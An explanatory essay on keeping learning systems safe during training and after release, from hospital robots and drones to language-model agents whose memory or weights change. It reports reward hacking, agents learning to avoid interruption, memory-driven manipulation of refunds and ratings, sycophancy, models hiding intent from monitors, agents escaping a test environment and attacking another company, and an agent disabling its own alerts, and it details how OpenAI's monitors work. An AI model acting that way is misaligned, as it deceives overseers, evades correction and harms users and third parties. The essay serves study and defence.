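Monitoring the assumptions is still limited by what the sensors can detect, but engineers can sometimes test them at an easier moment. For example, they could brake the car hard from 5 metres per second in an empty yard every morning. It would stop in about 1.6 metres with good brakes and 2.5 metres with the worn ones, a difference that is easy to measure. Brakes usually wear slowly enough for a daily test to be useful, but a floor can become wet between one delivery and the next. The hospital robot therefore needs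 either a sensor that reliably detects water or a speed low enough to stop on a wet floor.

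## Does a safety objective hold while learning is under way?

A robot that cannot measure grip could still learn to slow down in slippery corridors, such as those near the laundry, if its objective penalised skidding. But it would have to skid to learn this. Most proofs about safety objectives also cover only the policy at the end of training. When a component learns in operation, every earlier policy also controls the real machine, and training may never end.

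### Harm before the penalty takes effect

A penalty for crashes teaches the robot nothing until it has crashed. For the earlier shortcut, which gains 1 point and has a crash probability of 0.001, the chance of making n trips without a crash is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is 37 per cent for 1,000 trips and still 5 per cent for 3,000.

Even one crash may not be enough to make the robot stop using the shortcut. Suppose the robot loses 1,500 points for a crash and judges the shortcut by its average score over all trips so far. If the first crash comes on trip 1,000, the average is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the robot stops using the shortcut. If it comes on trip 3,000, the average is still 0.5, and the robot keeps using the shortcut until it crashes again. There is a 22 per cent chance that the first 1,500 trips are free of crashes, in which case a single crash will not make the robot stop. If 200 robots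 share their data, they complete 1,000 trips after five each, but they need just as many crashes to learn to avoid the shortcut.

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) point out that a learner is especially likely to make wrong decisions early in operation. They list as an open problem how a system can learn from negative outcomes when those outcomes must still be safe.

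OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well learners respect safety limits during training. The stated aim was to develop algorithms that would, for example, let a self-driving car learn to avoid accidents without having any. One way to compare algorithms is by their average rate of safety violations over the whole of training, which includes violations during learning as well as those by the final policy.

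Penalties can do very badly by that standard. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight path in five seconds. The drone earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path and had limits on its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. They trained each design five times.

With no penalty for violations, the drone broke a limit in 82.8 per cent of training steps. Penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point per violation reduced this to 78.0, 67.0 and 74.5 per cent, and with larger penalties the drone failed to learn the task. When a safety filter corrected its actions during training, the drone broke a limit in only 0.22 per cent of steps. These violations remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a correction. They also tried Constrained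 Policy Optimization, the method that comes closest to keeping average cost within its limit after every update, but it did not learn the task.

A common reply is that learners should make their mistakes in simulation. Engineers can crash a simulated robot thousands of times and start it at the dangerous doorway as often as they like, so training can include many accidents that would otherwise be rare. Ray, Achiam and Amodei described training mostly or entirely in simulation as typical in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but they expected training to move into the real world because some things, such as people's interactions with machines, are hard to simulate.

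Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers in simulation and then flew them on a real drone. They randomly varied the simulated dynamics and added noise to prepare the controllers for differences between simulation and reality. The filter's model still had larger errors on the real drone, with a measured maximum of 0.127, compared with 0.021 in the earlier simulation, though the two models differed. Because of outliers, they designed the filter for an error of only 0.052, so its guarantee did not cover the largest errors they had measured.

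Simulation also helps less after release. Engineers can add a hospital's new carpet to the simulator only once they know about it, and by then the robot may have been driving on it for a week.

A second reply is to keep a supervisor in place throughout learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a valid filter keeps the machine safe throughout training, and that training behind it does not lower final performance as long as the filter is permissive enough. In experiments on two tasks, the filter prevented violations as predicted. On one of them, learners trained behind a filter also scored substantially higher than Constrained Policy Optimization did with the same amount of training. This is good evidence for filters, but the safety during learning comes from the filter rather than the objective.

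### Asking instead of trying

A learner can also avoid dangerous trials by asking someone who already knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often it would have to ask. In the paper's model, the learner faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action or at least the one the mentor would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

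The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each decision. A robot that is safe with probability 0.9999 at each of 10,000 decisions has a nearly perfect average, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. In standard learning theory, only the average loss per decision has to shrink towards zero. Plaut and colleagues require the total loss to shrink towards zero, so that over a long enough period the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe comes as close as desired to the mentor's.

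The learner never observes the probabilities. It can only reuse advice from similar situations, and the model limits how badly this can go wrong:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action y in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action in x. L limits how quickly the mentor's action for situation x′ can become dangerous as x moves away from x′.

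Even with this help, a learner cannot avoid catastrophe in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks about an ever smaller share of situations, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe over time, even if the mentor would never cause one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. The learner then gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrongly about half the time in them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

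The learner can ask the mentor less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in one place. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, the situations can come in any order.

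Under either condition, their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. As the running time grows, its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of situations in which it asks for help both approach zero.

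The share of questions may approach zero very slowly. If a situation consists of n measured quantities and the learner makes T decisions, the bound on this share falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many decisions with one quantity and more than four trillion times as many with ten. The real number of questions may be lower, since this is only an upper bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that a hospital's robot will soon stop asking.

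The result also depends on a mentor who answers before the robot acts and follows a fixed policy from the known class. The mentor must almost always be safe, because the learner's safety is measured against the mentor's. For example, a nurse who knows the building on an ordinary day may give bad advice after the floors change. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for a learner that must also earn rewards when some of its actions cannot be undone.

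### When the score and the harm come apart

A learner can maximise its objective and still be dangerous, because designers have to represent harm by something a computer can measure. Suppose the hospital robot is penalised 1 point for every step it spends too close to a person, much like the warning signal for obstacles described earlier. It takes ten steps a second and is too close to a patient for one metre of corridor. At 0.5 metres per second, it spends 20 steps there and loses 20 points, but at 2 metres per second it loses only 5.

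Speeding up cuts the robot's measured cost by three-quarters, but a collision with the patient would have 16 times the energy, and the robot would need 0.61 metres to stop on dry vinyl instead of 0.08. The Lagrangian method cannot correct this error by increasing the weight on the cost, because that only gives the robot a stronger incentive to speed past the patient.

Such a loophole may be rare among the policies a robot could follow, but learning tends to find it. If one policy in 1,000 exploits it, a learner that tries 1,000 policies at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and after 10,000 it is almost certain to. The learner gains from a loophole on the first try, whereas a risky shortcut may bring no penalty for thousands of trips. Most learners improve step by step instead of searching at random, which makes a gradual loophole, such as driving slightly faster, even easier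 to find.

In one documented case, the bicycle learner described earlier repeatedly earned its bonus by riding laps of about 125 to 315 metres that brought it no closer to the goal. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, cite a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

The drone experiment shows a milder version of the problem. The reward measured only the distance from the figure-eight path, but the path went beyond the permitted area, so a perfect score required breaking the position limit. A drone trained with no penalty scored 222 of a possible 250 points when it flew without a filter, and it broke the limits. Training with a penalty of 1 per violation led to fewer violations in these tests, but the score fell to 207. This conflict was easy to see because the researchers set both the path and the limits. In a hospital, people might not notice that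 the danger count is falling because of faster driving.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues warn in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a hand-written reward can omit details that matter for safety. Developers can instead learn the reward from people's judgements, as they do for chatbots, but people struggle to convey limits that rarely apply. Even a correct reward does not guarantee safe behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

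Designers can repair a measure once they find the loophole. For the corridor, they could penalize both time and speed near people. They can also track a second measure of harm that is not used in training, such as the number of complaints from staff. If the measure used in training falls but complaints do not, they have a reason to stop the learning and investigate.

A supervisor protects better against a loophole because its decisions do not depend on the score. If it enforces a speed limit near people, the robot cannot rush past a patient, however many points that would earn. But the supervisor protects only against the harms in its specification. One designed to prevent collisions would not stop the robot from gradually wearing out the floor.

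Bragg and Habli also warn against very strict limits, because too many constraints could prevent a learner from reducing risk in ways its designers never thought of. This is a reason to leave the learner some freedom, but not to rely on the objective alone, since engineers may be unable to tell a safer method from a loophole until they have examined it.

### What a learner picks up behind a filter

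Even if the objective is right, a filter can hide the consequences of dangerous actions from the learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes several ways to combine a filter with a learner. If engineers add the filter only after training, the learner may never learn to choose safe actions. If they use it during training, the learner explores more safely but may become dependent on it. They can also add the filter's corrections to the objective, so that the learner is trained to propose safe actions itself.

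Suppose the robot proposes to take a blind corner at 1.5 metres per second. The filter slows it to 0.5, and the robot earns 0.5 points for its progress. The designer can record this event in different ways:

| Training method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 |
| Executed action | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 |
| Proposed action with a penalty of 1 | 1.5 m/s | −0.5 |

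The first record makes the fast proposal appear safe, because the learner treats the filter as part of its environment. The second correctly describes what the robot did but omits the proposal. Only the third can train the learner not to propose 1.5 metres per second again.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods, and a combination of the last two, on a pendulum and on a simulated drone that had to hover in a disturbance. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. The filtered learners never broke safety limits during training, while the unfiltered ones did so even after their performance had levelled off.

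On the drone, the penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions across the algorithms. With the penalty, the filtered learners outperformed the unfiltered ones. Training on executed actions helped when the filter made the smallest possible correction, but hurt when it replaced the unsafe action with a random safe one. This agrees with the earlier Neural Simplex experiment, in which penalties worked and training on the fallback's actions failed.

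The effect of training on executed actions also depends on the learning algorithm. PPO, which trained the figure-eight drone, is an on-policy method, so it assumes that its training data come from its current policy. Executed actions break this assumption whenever the filter changes them. In the pendulum task, with a filter that made minimal corrections, one version of PPO trained on executed actions still needed correction in 28 per cent of steps on average. The figure was 3 per cent after training on proposed actions and zero with the penalty. Off-policy methods are better suited to executed actions because they can learn from actions that their policy did not choose.

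The textbook recommends training the critic, the part of a learner that estimates how good an action is, on the actions the robot executed. If the critic is trained on proposed actions instead, it can attribute the result of the filter's replacement action to a proposal the robot never carried out. This may be harmless for a learner that will always have its filter, since a proposal to take a corner fast does lead to the robot taking it slowly. It becomes dangerous if the filter ever stops working.

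Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the filter's effect. They penalised each correction in proportion to its squared size. The drones trained with a filter also began every training episode in a state from which the filter could keep them safe. A robot in service cannot always start from such a state.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
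| With filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

When the penalty was small, the drone flew well with the filter but could hardly follow the path without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed most of this reliance, with a score only 3.4 points below the best filtered score, although results without the filter varied widely between tests. Every version broke the limits without the filter, even those that scored well, though larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

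The drone trained without a filter had the opposite problem. It lost about 22 points when the researchers added one, and its commands changed more abruptly because it kept trying actions that the filter corrected. On the real drone, training with the filter raised the score by up to 20 per cent over training with neither a filter nor a penalty.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that engineers should leave the filter on permanently. That answers the objection about reliance as long as the filter works. But a supervisor may have to shut down when its sensors fail, as Auto GCAS does, and a learner that flies well only with its filter is then a poor backup. The loss of 3.4 points therefore seems acceptable in exchange for less reliance on the filter, provided the fallback remains the main protection.

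### Interruptions the learner should ignore

A penalty for interventions also creates an incentive to prevent them. The robot can avoid the penalty by driving safely, but it might also do so by choosing corridors where the supervisor's sensors work badly. Interruptions can distort learning even without a penalty, because the robot receives no reward while it is stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. In a simplified version, an outdoor trip earns an average of 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. A robot might similarly learn to disable its stop button.

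A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions do not affect what it learns in the long run. Even after many interruptions, it should come to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once.

Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate the long-run value Q of each action in each state. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state, both move their estimate towards a target:

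Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the new state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the new state)

Suppose the robot can repeat a side route worth 0.9 points a step or take a main route worth 1. On every second step of the main route, a person may force it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 and no interruptions, the side route is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and the main route 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the main route is worth less than 1.75, which is below the side route's 1.8.

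Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so it learns the lower value for the main route and settles on the side route, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's target uses the best action available, whether or not the person let the robot take it, so its estimate for the main route still approaches 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its target with one drawn from the learner's own policy.

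The proof has a drawback for a safety device, because it requires that an interruption sometimes fails to take effect. Otherwise, a robot that someone always stops in the same place may never learn what lies beyond it. The probability that an interruption works must rise towards 1, for example as 1 − c/ln t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores about 7 per cent of commands to stop after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this figure but cannot bring it to zero. Engineers can make every interruption take effect, but they then lose the guarantee that the robot learns the best policy.

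The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other and that the reward is correct. The first assumption excludes the irreparable accidents that Plaut and colleagues study. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning algorithm can have this property, and they mention policy-search methods, the family that includes PPO, as an unresolved case.

Their aim seems to conflict with training a learner on its supervisor's interventions. The conflict is smaller if engineers separate interventions by cause. When the supervisor brakes because the robot approached a corner too fast, the robot should learn from it. When a nurse stops the robot to let a bed pass, the robot did nothing wrong, and a penalty might teach it to avoid the ward. A log of why each stop occurred would let engineers penalise the robot only for stops caused by its own mistakes. They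 would still need to keep the stop button and the supervisor's sensors beyond the robot's control, because these penalties also give it an incentive to stop the supervisor from detecting its mistakes.

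## Do these safeguards carry over to language models that keep changing?

Engineers can put a robot's stop button out of its reach and measure its speed independently. A language model acts mainly by producing text, and a monitor often has little else to judge it by. Engineers can also calculate a robot's stopping distance, but they have no equivalent formula for setting a safety margin on text. How well supervisors and safety objectives can work for a language model depends first on which parts of the system change.

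### What changes after release

Most deployed chatbots still have frozen weights, according to a lawyer writing in Mint in 2026. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its network. Frozen weights are a good thing for now, according to Transformer, because hostile users could otherwise teach a model racism, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. Developers issue new weights in separate releases. Customers can also train a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, as Google allows for Gemini, but someone has to start that training and deploy the result.

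Day-to-day changes are mostly in the material around the weights. Many products are now agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent may save notes about past tasks, write small programs and reuse them, or revise its instructions. These all count as learning in operation, even though the weights stay the same.

Some research designs also change weights during use. In Google's Titans, a small memory network updates its weights whenever it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays frozen.

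### A model that writes its own training notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a method called SEAL, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a model produces the material for its own updates. For learning facts, it works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage.
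2. A short round of extra training on those statements produces an altered copy of the model.
3. The altered copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers compare several self-edits for each passage and train the model to write more like the one that gave the best answers.

The model had 7 billion parameters and at first answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5 per cent. Adding the model's own notes to the training raised the score to 39.7 per cent, and after two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model reached 47.0 per cent. Using notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

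In another test, a model with a billion parameters made self-edits, choosing how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and how to train on them. The researchers tried five self-edits on each of eight puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer. The success rate was 20 per cent before the model had learned to make these choices and zero with no extra training. The 72.5 per cent is the share of self-edits that worked, not the share of puzzles solved, as Mint describes it. The researchers had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with good training settings.

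The reward in SEAL depends only on correct answers, so it does not encourage the model to preserve anything else. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. They suggest penalising such losses in the reward. The same penalty could protect refusals of harmful requests if the designers included refusals among the skills to preserve.

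They also suggest letting the model write its own test questions for material that comes with none. This would be a weak update gate, because a model that misread the passage could put the same error in both the notes and the questions. A gate with independent questions looks more practical. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. That was slow for training but would be a short wait before an update, though a proper safety test would take longer.

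SEAL also limits what an update can be. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model. SEAL allows only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies, so engineers can record and inspect every change.

### When experience makes an agent less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how an agent's safety changes as it improves at its tasks. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without access to those strategies. The model's weights were the same in both conditions.

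In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's work on ordinary programming exercises. After 20 rounds, it settled on having the model write three answers and choose among them. The table shows how the two agents handled requests for harmful code. The last column shows the results after the researchers added an instruction meant to restore caution.

| What changed | Outcome | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
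|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result does not show whether the strategies themselves caused the damage or whether any long text before the request would have had a similar effect. The workflow result may have a simpler explanation. If each of the three answers had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the 5.6 per cent observed. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could choose a more detailed harmful answer over a harmless one. Like the robot that keeps proposing routes until one passes, the agent had more chances to produce something unsafe, although its underlying model had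 not changed.

An agent's memory can also make it suddenly less safe. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. In a related test with 40 hand-written cases, agents with misleading memories acted against the interests of users or businesses in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote those memories, so the figure measures how readily models follow a bad pattern but not how often ordinary use creates one.

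In a test of tools that agents write for themselves, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a program for the first task and reuse it for the second, where a flaw in the program would matter. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. The test had no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for each task, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from reuse.

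Agents were also poor at vetting outside tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of software projects containing hidden malicious code. When it was told to check for danger first, it refused 69.0 per cent, so a gate relying on the agent's own judgement would still have let in nearly a third.

Changes to weights had a more gradual effect. Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for current models.

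### What would the safe set be?

A robot's designers can write down its safe set because they can measure the distance to a collision and because the brakes are always available. A language model's designers have neither advantage. "Take two tablets" is good advice for one patient and dangerous for another, so its safety depends on who reads it and what that person does next.

A supervisor cannot use its inputs to distinguish the two cases, just as with the wet and dry floors, but the model can at least ask the patient a question.

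Designers can avoid part of the difficulty by defining the safe set in terms of access instead of meaning. A supervisor can check whether an agent is trying to pay out more than £50 without understanding the reason for the payment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a large-scale version of this approach: the company trains its most capable models without live internet access. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company's systems, OpenAI adds that it should not rely on such isolation alone. Limits on access also don't prevent harm caused by what a model says.

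The fallback is just as hard to define. Refusal is the closest thing to braking, but it can leave someone in danger. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, a medical agent had learned from its memory that reassurance earned good ratings. When a user reported having been shot, it offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. Refusing to answer would have been no more helpful. A fixed message telling the person to call the emergency services would be a better fallback, and engineers could write and check it in advance. But they would need a different message for each kind of emergency, and a monitor that could detect which one applied.

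Pausing an agent is not always safe either. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new database. If a supervisor stops it after it has deleted the old records but before it has written the new ones, the hospital has neither. If engineers require the agent to copy the records and check the copy before deleting the originals, it can stop at any point without losing anything. Email needs a similar arrangement, because a message can't be recalled once someone has read it and is therefore within the safe set only while it waits in the outbox.

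### How fast can people intervene?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a supervisor for models whose weights are changing. The supervisor covers reinforcement learning runs, tests and the company's own use of its models. These models are not public chatbots learning from their users, and OpenAI is reporting on its own system.

According to NDTV Profit, the system has four layers:

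- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to raise many false alarms and also passes on a random 5 per cent of what they clear. Training runs for the most capable models skip this layer and go straight to the next.
- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. In these training runs it does so when the agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.
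- If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's records with outside evidence such as network logs, then decides whether to alert a person.

In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These monitors were not running on the tests where the July incident began, but OpenAI has since replayed that incident through the improved system. The replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the other company's systems were breached. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a news report in Spanish, notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this replay.

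The delay matters in the same way as the delay in a robot's brakes. If an agent takes r irreversible actions a minute, the number it completes before it stops is

n = r(t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where t₁ is the time until the alert, t₂ the further time until a person decides, and t₃ the time until the stop takes effect. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, gives 35 seconds as the longest that OpenAI's research systems take to halt a model's output after a stop command. With the September delays and an immediate decision, an agent sending two emails a minute would send about 37 before it stopped. An outbox that held every message for 20 minutes would let the person cancel all of them. For actions that cannot wait, such as a payment during a phone call, only a check before each action would be fast enough.

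Pausing a training run is more practical than pausing most uses of a language model, because no customer is waiting for the output. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff are expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some alerts can also pause activity automatically. But pauses can cause long delays. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

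False alarms limit the system too. Diario TI reports that only alerts from training runs of the most capable models can wake someone at night. Alerts from most other activity reach people only in working hours, and OpenAI has switched alerts off for internal use of its coding agent. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks and found gaps that may have left some activity unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these gaps, but the testers did not assess the later changes.

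OpenAI has not published detection rates, so its account shows how quickly the system reacted to the incidents it caught, but not what share of incidents it catches. The random 5 per cent sample could help estimate that share. If the sample revealed three real problems that the classifiers had cleared, the classifiers would have missed about 60 in all, assuming the later layers judged the sample correctly.

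An agent can also disable its own monitoring by mistake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. As with the robot's stop button, the simplest remedy is not to give the agent permission to change the alerts.

### Objectives that reward approval or punish candour

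Changing a language model's training objective can weaken a restraint that its designers meant to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI had trained and tested the new version before releasing it, and the model was not learning from users while they talked to it.

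Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal but gains 2 points in user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the gain is worth 0.8 and the honest answer scores higher. At a weight of 0.6, the gain is worth 1.2 and the flattering answer scores higher. Raising the weight on ratings can therefore defeat the restraint on flattery without changing the restraint itself. The refund agent made much the same mistake through its memory, without a new release or any change to its model weights.

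The opposite approach is to penalise a model for what a monitor finds, for example in the reasoning that many recent models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led them to hide their intent. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data.

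This conflicts with the view that a supervisor should also teach. In the pendulum and drone experiments, penalties for rejected actions worked well, probably because those supervisors judged the action itself. Unlike a drone, which cannot make a fast approach look slow, a language model can describe a bad plan in innocent words. Here too, a supervisor must follow Wan and colleagues' rule against relaxing a check based only on what the learner says.

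If the reward is left alone and a model earns points by exploiting a flaw in its task, training will keep reinforcing the exploit until someone repairs the task. A possible compromise is to penalise only harm that shows up in independent evidence, such as network logs, and to use the model's written reasoning only for detection. Even then, the model might learn to avoid leaving that evidence.

### Can testing keep pace?

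Mint's article argues that tests before release lose their value once weights change during use. A model that has learned from a hospital's records, for example, might have acquired dangerous knowledge that nobody tested for. Tests before release can also miss problems in models with fixed weights. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

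More tests help, but they cannot cover every situation. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only in real use, and describes a way to find them from users' responses. OpenAI says in its post on measuring alignment that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

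On the other side, developers can keep versions, undo changes and monitor the results. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI was able to return to the previous version within days. The company now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Memory should be easier to manage than weights, because people can read, copy and delete stored notes. Restoring the refund agent's notes from round 50 would probably have removed the bad lesson without changing the model.

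A provider could also test each new note before the agent uses it, by asking the agent a fixed set of questions with the note in place. If a note makes 10 per cent of answers unsafe, a test of ten questions will miss the problem 35 per cent of the time, but a test of a hundred will almost never miss it. Even a perfect rollback affects only what the agent does next and does not recover refunds it has already paid.

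The number of versions is a harder problem. If a million people use one model with separate memories, knowing the version of the weights does little to predict how the model will treat any one of them. Privacy limits how closely the provider can monitor each person's version, and OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers does not routinely pass flagged cases to its staff. The provider could instead test the rule for forming memories on many simulated users, as the trial of the adaptive insulin pump tested one rule on many people. Such a rule might fit the EU AI Act's exemption for changes described in advance, but the tests would have to cover a far wider range of experience than the pump's meals and glucose readings.

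Mint proposes dividing responsibility accordingly. Developers would have to build protections that survive continual learning, and organisations that let a model learn from their own data would then be strictly liable for any harm. A hospital, for example, would have a strong reason to be careful about what its model learns. But the proposal assumes that developers can build such protections. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the fixes for memory and self-training improved safety but did not restore it to its original level.
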